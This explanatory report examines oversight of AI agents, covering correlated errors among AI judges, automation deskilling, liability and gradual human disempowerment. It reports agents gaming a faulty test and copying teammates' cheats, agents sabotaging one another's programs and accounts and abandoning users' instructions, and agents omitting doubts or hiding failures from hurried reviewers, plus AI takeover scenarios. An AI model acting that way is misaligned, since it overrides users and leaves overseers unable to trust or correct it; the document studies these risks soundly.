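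An agent usually tests its code before submitting it, so the remaining mistakes are ones its tests missed, and a reviewer with the same information may well miss them too. Evidence from outside is more useful. Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains. Completion rose to 59% when agents that failed a hidden test were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to make repairs. Starting the agent afresh without the message did not help. A program ran the tests and sent the message, so no person was needed at the time, but the projects' developers had written the tests and so had decided what would count as correct.

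### Machines as rescuers

The message that verification had failed was also a small rescue, since it sent an agent back to a mistake it would otherwise have built on. In an emergency like the San Francisco power cut, AI rescuers could be added much faster than human ones. A taxi company could start hundreds of copies of a helper program within minutes, but would need months to hire and train 40 more people.

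But the copies might not be able to help. If they ran on software similar to the cars' and received the same camera images, they would probably hesitate at the same junctions. They would need something the cars lacked, such as the electricity company's map of the outage.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10% still get through. In between, the share of errors that both miss is

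p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses alone and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of errors get past both checkers. The second one has then caught only a little over half of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. They had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts this correlation into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of n:

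n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's nine models the answer is 2.2, and adding more models like them could never raise it above 2.6. All nine got the same 51 of 1,000 questions wrong, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The models are now old. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

A test with clearer right answers gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

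Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, which probably explains some of the overlap. Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that shared errors persisted across model families, prompts and training runs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

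A second AI checker can still be useful. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they outperformed every individual judge. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), 71.6% of GPT-5.5's programs passed their tests. This rose to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, and to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. But neither reviewer improved the programs Claude had written.

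Nor is a person always an independent checker: the nursing students tended to repeat the algorithm's mistakes when they saw its misleading predictions.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up new faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

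In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that accounted for about four-fifths of the agents.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
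| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid thinks agents treated the word "accepted" as permission. Agents could also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, but the rejected code stayed in the record for other agents to read.

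Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept overall cheating to 12% after three rounds, rather than the 30% seen without them. Warnings helped much less once the record showed a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents in that situation cheated despite a warning.

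These results come from one kind of programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So a team of agents does not have to behave this way, but testing each agent alone would not reveal whether the team will. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, much as StrongDM does with its scenarios.

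### Whose goals, and on whose authority

Setting goals is harder to hand over. Anthropic gave three agents access to the same server and told each to convert its software to a different programming language, without mentioning the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another's accounts. Some models were much better at making peace, with Mythos 5 agents reaching a truce in 98% of 120 runs. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene.

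In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the software perform best. The losers then dropped their users' instructions and let the winner take over. This was a sensible solution, but the users had not agreed to it. One user might have chosen TypeScript because their staff could not maintain anything else. A more capable agent might have guessed this, but it would still have needed permission to abandon its instructions.

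Agents can set goals for other agents, as a lead agent does when it assigns subtasks. They can also refuse an instruction for the user's sake. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should sometimes do this, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. The dog disobeys the command but serves the handler's purpose of arriving safely. An AI system's own purposes would count in the way the handler's do only if the system had interests that mattered morally, and people disagree about whether any does.

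Authority can also grow as agents pass it on. Suppose a manager lets an agent spend up to $500 on market data, and the agent starts ten helpers and gives each the same limit. Each helper has the agent's permission, but together they can spend $5,000, which the manager never approved. A program could enforce the original limit without anyone watching the helpers, but it would have to trace each permission back to the manager, who was entitled to set the limit. As Mirsky and colleagues point out, connecting agents does not establish who is responsible for each part of the work.

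### Who answers for the result

Bradshaw and colleagues thought that only people could be "problem holders". Someone responsible for a failure may have to explain it, fix it, pay for the damage or accept punishment. An agent can already do some of the explaining and fixing. But it cannot pay unless the law lets it own property, and it is unclear what would count as punishing it.

The law could assign responsibility differently, as it does for companies. A company has no mind of its own, but it can own property, sign contracts and owe damages. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

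One weakness of the comparison with companies is that people own and run them. A fine costs the shareholders money, and a court can jail a director. If a firm could set up an AI "person" that owned $10,000, and the AI caused $1 million of damage, the victims would get back 1% of their losses. The law could require insurance, but the firm would probably end up paying for it, so the cost would still fall on people.

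In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein support legal status for a different reason. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, because a system that can gain by trading with people, and has something to lose, would have less reason to fight them for control. It could also use its property to pay damages.

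Pope Leo XIV took the opposite view in October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under such a law, victims could claim compensation without the AI system having any legal status.

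Insisting that a person be responsible can be unfair to that person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The person protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* includes the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly it. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

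Code review could easily put people in this position. Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve 200 agent-written changes in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, too little to understand most of them. If one change deletes customers' data, the company can still point to the engineer's approval. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that unreviewed code like StrongDM's upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Requiring approval from an engineer who has no time to review the code would leave this problem unsolved and make it harder to see.

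Holding people responsible for work is fairer when they can control it. Many open-source projects allow contributors to use AI but require them to disclose it, stay involved and be accountable, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). Those contributors can choose how much code to submit and how carefully to test it first. The engineer with 200 approvals doesn't have that choice, but the company does, because it sets the quota and decides what its agents may do. The company could answer for the agents' work without having anyone follow it closely, provided it can stop the agents and pay for any damage.

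## How overseeing capable agents weakens the overseer

An engineer who has time to review every change may still get worse at reviewing them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice because the machine handles the easy cases, but taking over requires more skill than normal running because something has usually gone wrong with the plant. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

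Monitoring a computer is also difficult. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable.

Overseeing capable agents could weaken the overseer in at least five ways. People can stop paying attention, lose track of what the machine is doing, approve its output out of habit, or forget how to do the work, and newcomers may never learn it. It matters which is happening because attention can return after a break, while a lost skill may take months to rebuild.

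### Attention, awareness and habit

Bainbridge's evidence for the limits of attention came from experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. People watched a clock-like hand for up to two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and within about half an hour they were missing more of them. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare faults for long, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Reading an agent's work is much less dull than Mackworth's task, so attention may fall more slowly.

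An attentive expert can still lack situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly, like the crew of Air France Flight 447, doesn't have that time. A programmer who hasn't followed an agent's work also lacks situation awareness when the program breaks, but can often take half an hour to catch up.

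There is direct evidence that people who use AI agents approve actions out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, someone who approves a command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

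These are all reports of failures, so they don't show how often approvals go wrong. Approving quickly can be reasonable after hundreds of harmless requests, but it becomes dangerous when a harmful request looks like the others.

### Colonoscopy without AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done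 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study is observational, and something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients, and the centres did almost twice as many of the studied examinations in the second period. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In trials, AI had raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight points, yet doctors using AI at these centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The patients or the working conditions may have changed, or doctors may have become less thorough both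 with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

If AI was the cause, it may have affected the doctors' attention more than their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the doctors had become less focused and motivated when working without AI. They argued that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, which also makes a rapid loss of skill less plausible.

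An effect on attention might disappear once the AI was gone. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

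| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, since it appeared while the doctors were still using AI on other days. Or the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The Norwegian trial had no group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

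The longest follow-up, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covers 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline even though AI was still in use in the other rooms, which counts against the Polish result. The doctors who had been better at finding adenomas kept improving. But this study was also observational, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

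Aviation offers some indirect support. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. The paper also cites evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and an overseer of AI agents needs mostly thinking skills.

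Any loss must be weighed against the benefits of AI while it is in use. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities, with some facilities randomly chosen to receive AI. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. A doctor who comes to depend on AI may therefore do better for patients on most days but worse when it is unavailable.

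### Skills that newcomers never acquire

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of whom had coded for at least seven years but had never used a particular library, a package of ready-made code. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to catch an agent's mistakes. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

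Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took only about two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered later.

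In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a dozen fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more without it. People who had just lost the AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The method of excluding weak participants probably inflated this gap, and when the researchers corrected the method in a second experiment, the figures were 71% and 77%. Participants took the test within minutes of losing the AI, so some of the difference could be a temporary lapse in effort.

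Two longer studies are less conclusive about cause because neither assigned AI at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, which used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower progress among those not on the rosters of two elite contests, but not among those who were. A retrospective comparison of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), even found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

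Newcomers therefore seem to learn less when AI does the work for them, at least in the short run. The evidence that experts lose existing skills is weaker.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It claims that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities needed to oversee it, and that developers and the organisations using agents are making this worse. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They then practise the underlying work less, which makes the next review harder. Mitchell and colleagues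 want developers and employers to treat an overseer's needs as seriously as an agent's capability.

They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a success. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is an even weaker sign that the work was right.

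Suppose an agent can end a report with a list of three doubtful figures or leave the list out. A hurried manager will approve the report more often when the list is left out, because nothing in it prompts a question. Training that rewards approval will then teach the agent to omit its doubts, although no developer wanted this, and later managers will have less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could hide its failures there.

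Each step is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. But they present the loop as a possibility and do not measure one. The loop would be weaker where developers reward an agent for passing hidden tests, because a careless approval then has little influence on training.

### Three objections

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply, correctly, that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise and keep track of. They also cite people's own reports of failing attention and lower brain connectivity during AI use, but neither shows lasting harm. Finally, they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The Norwegian and Japanese results give the objection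 some support, and Anthropic's experienced users had adapted in one sense, by approving fewer individual steps and interrupting more often. That may be a better way to supervise an agent, but it does not give users practice at the work itself.

Better tools might also solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations help only people with the skill and energy to assess them, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. This is consistent with the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, which left people accepting as many wrong answers as before and feeling surer about them. Mitchell and colleagues add that no display can cure exhaustion or make up for an unqualified reviewer. Their argument is less convincing against tools that remove the need for human review, such as the automated check that now replaces most approvals in Claude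 Code. Such tools spare people the fatigue of reading 200 prompts, though people may also know less about what the agent is doing.

The most far-reaching objection is that better-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that safety rules require oversight now, and that no agent can suit everyone, because users' needs conflict. They also warn that if developers align agents by training them on the preferences of people whose judgement is declining, the training can reward behaviour that prevents good oversight. This is a strong argument against relying on approvals alone. But a legal requirement for oversight is not evidence that the oversight works, and close supervision of an imperfect agent can still be a poor use of someone's time if its failures are rare enough or do little enough harm.

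### Whether better machines make the problem worse

Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers in practice. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled reviewer catches while it is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the worst catches 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker catches only 21.5%, while the one with the worst catches 75.0%. Retraining staff narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods.

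The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and still choose it, because a better checker lowers the total expected cost of errors and practice. So letting skills fade can be sensible, depending on what the remaining failures cost.

At a hypothetical company, a missed ordinary failure costs $1,000 and a missed severe one costs $1 million. Its practised overseers catch 80% of each kind, and its unpractised ones catch 20%.

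| Machine and overseers | Ordinary failures a year | Severe failures a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine, practised | 1,000 | 1 | $400,000 |
| Better machine, practised | 10 | 0.5 | $102,000 |
| Better machine, unpractised | 10 | 0.5 | $408,000 |
| Machine that also rarely fails severely, unpractised | 10 | 0.01 | $16,000 |

With the better machine, losing practice costs the company $306,000 a year, and all but $6,000 of that comes from severe failures. This cancels the whole benefit of the better machine, although the company's everyday results would barely change. Paying $50,000 a year for practice would be worthwhile.

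In the last row, severe failures have become rarer by the same factor as ordinary ones. Practised overseers would reduce the loss from $16,000 to $4,000, which would not justify spending $50,000 on practice. Bainbridge's argument therefore weakens as machines improve if severe failures also become rarer. It still largely holds if engineers remove mainly the common faults, which are the easiest to test for.

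The company can also undo the improvement by giving a trusted machine riskier work. If a severe failure then cost $10 million and still happened once every two years, lost practice would cost about $3 million a year.

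## Whether being needed protects people

The joint-activity view is about whether work goes well. It gives a reason to object to a company relying less on its staff only if the company then makes more errors or recovers from them more slowly. But people have influence over companies and governments partly because these organisations can't run without them, so agents that did every job perfectly could still leave people with less say over what happens to them.

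Making a system work better can leave the people in it less protected. Train drivers who can halt a city by striking are a weakness in the transport system, but this also gives them bargaining power. Driverless trains might make the service more reliable and also end that power. So experiments on whether people improve a machine's results cannot show whether people would be safe if nobody needed them.

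### The argument in five steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this second argument. In condensed form, it runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and service.
2. AI systems could supply most of this instead, often better or more cheaply.
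3. Competition will push companies and states to use them, because those that hold back will fall behind.
4. People's deliberate ways of steering institutions, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, will then lose much of their force.
5. Losses in one area will spread to others, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence lawmakers, until people can no longer recover their influence.

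Institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues look at how the state depends on people for taxes, security and law. A government funded by income tax has a reason to educate its people, because educated people earn more. It can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, because they might refuse orders or let someone overthrow it. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. All these restraints would weaken if most tax came from AI companies' profits and AI systems policed the streets and interpreted the laws.

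*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. It concentrates on the first reason, which would disappear if AI did the work. Companies would stop hiring juniors and then cut more senior jobs, and governments would have less to gain from paying for schools.

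Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a narrower argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power has so far needed other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for instance, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI soldiers and officials loyal to one leader would remove this check. A developer who secretly made its AI systems loyal to itself might also remove it, as might a small group with sole access to the most capable systems. In these cases a few people would gain control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also fear a world that nobody controls.

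The need for human soldiers does not always protect people, since soldiers have carried out many coups themselves. An army of machines that reliably refused illegal orders could be safer than a human one, so the danger depends on whom the machines obey.

### Evidence from oil states

Drago and Laine compare the future they fear with rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing their people's work. Many political scientists believe in a "resource curse", in which rulers can neglect the public because their money comes from natural resources. Oil provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine. Corporate taxes of every kind provide only 11.5% in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

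The evidence for a resource curse is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to track how each country's politics changed with its resource income. Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo found no systematic link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy.

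Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments captured it during the 1970s. If so, the harm comes from rulers getting the money directly, not from the oil itself.

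Norway shows that a country can avoid the resource curse. Raw materials made up 62% of its exports in 2010, compared with 50% of Russia's (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and mostly honest civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) reported that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The oil evidence therefore gives more reason to worry that authoritarian states will stay authoritarian than that established democracies will collapse.

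Norway is only a partial test, however. Oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, so the government still needs other taxpayers. Like every oil state, it also needs people as soldiers, nurses and engineers. No government has yet been able to do without its people, so we can't learn from oil states how a government would behave if it could.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Yet Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had good reason to win people over. People who could overthrow a ruler may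 therefore have leverage even if the ruler doesn't need their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to weaken this leverage too.

### Needed but exploited, protected but not needed

Being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers and used force to stop them from leaving. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human trafficking is still widespread, and that states have seized property and committed genocide while relying on human labour. They argue that dependence still set a limit, because a system that didn't support basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit gave people only weak protection, and the collapse came too late for many of the victims.

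Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold what others need. The Black Death made workers scarce in fourteenth-century England, and wages rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down, because workers could leave for a better offer. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to a labour shortage by binding peasants to the land. Acting together also helps, because a railway can replace one driver in a week but not all of them.

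Most pensioners no longer work, but many governments treat them generously. *Intergenerational injustice and party politics* argues that Britain's "grey vote" has influenced government decisions at the expense of young people. In Czechia, people over 65 outnumber children under 15 by more than 30%, and older people are more likely to vote. The ANO party courted older voters in 2025 by promising larger pension increases and a cap on the retirement age, according to The Brussels Times' *Czech elections show how ageing electorates can tilt democracies toward populism*.

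This is good evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among people who are still needed. The workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old, and so do the police and officials who would have to carry out any attack on pensioners' rights. Young children can't vote or strike, but their parents can. So we can't tell from either group what would happen in a society where nobody's labour was needed.

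Moral beliefs also protect people. Rich countries support people with severe disabilities who will never pay much tax, and self-interest alone doesn't explain this well. Drago and Laine accept that moral change and wealth have both improved how societies treat people, and AI could make generosity cheaper. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. If output grew tenfold and the relative prices of what people buy stayed the same, keeping everyone at their present standard of living would take about 7% of output. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which could raise those prices.

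### How quickly people could lose their bargaining power

Current agents can't supply most of what people supply, but that might change with little warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that combine people and AI. As AI improves, firms may reduce their human share gradually, or an industry may replace people abruptly once production by AI becomes cheaper. Both can happen in turn. If only the AI's ability to coordinate improves, for example, unemployment in such a model can rise slowly and then spike. Workers who judge their bargaining power by the unemployment rate could then overestimate how long it will last.

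The loss might also be uneven. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model that includes the labour that goes into making AI. In that model, wages fall in absolute terms for people who compete with AI, but grow faster than GDP for those who build it or work alongside it. These builders and collaborators would keep their bargaining power, but they might not use it to help anyone else.

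Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would quietly accept gradual disempowerment. He objects that accounts of it include the feedback that worsens it but omit feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as conflict and organised resistance. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who fear replacement could strike or form a new party years before AI could replace them. This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, because people would be resisting while they were still needed, but it does not show that they would succeed.

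Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, puts these scenarios at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. Waiting may make this harder. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions delegate to AI because people are less efficient, people then lose the capacity to do the work, and resistance becomes harder as a result. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, which summarises that argument, also questions whether institutions serve people as well today as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the means of correcting them may already be weak.

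### Votes, ownership and law

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but worry that voting will decide less because politicians will rely on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret laws.

Somebody also has to enforce the result of an election. Today, a president who loses and refuses to leave needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the president, the voters could do little. If the systems obeyed the constitution, the vote could count for as much as before, even though the state no longer needed the voters' labour.

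Ownership could replace wages as a source of income. Companies today serve their shareholders fairly well, though most shareholders know little about what the companies do each day. If AI made companies much more profitable, their owners would benefit without having to work. But many people own few shares or none. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses one remedy, universal basic capital, which would give every citizen an equity stake. This protection would still depend on courts upholding owners' rights.

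Paying people from taxes on AI has a similar weakness. They would depend on the state for income, but the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since it protects people from the economy by making them more vulnerable to the government. The government would also collect the money directly, which Andersen and Ross blame for the resource curse.

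*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should introduce token taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It overstates its comparison with oil-rich countries by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But Norway's experience supports the paper's point about timing, because Norway had strong democratic institutions before it had oil money.

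### AI systems that cannot survive without people

A separate argument is that even an AI system hostile to people has a reason to keep some of them alive. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement, and people do much of the physical work of providing these, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop running.

A self-sufficient AI population, as described in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), would remove that reason. It is a set of AI systems, together with robots, factories, mines and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Beyond doing tasks unaided, the systems would have to repair their own buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and find new materials when the old ones ran out. In January 2026 Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was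 more likely than not within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about when AI will be able to do without people. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that robots lack the dexterity of human hands and need too many repairs. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth using. Some of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also not in any textbook. Cotra replies that the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence, not their bodies, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the work that limits chip production. Both are making judgements about technology that doesn't exist yet, and the gap between their forecasts suggests how uncertain the date is.

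Until then, this dependence might prevent extinction, but it wouldn't necessarily leave people in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still needing people for important physical tasks. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI system can direct their every move. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects a period of AI-directed human labour before robots can run factories alone.

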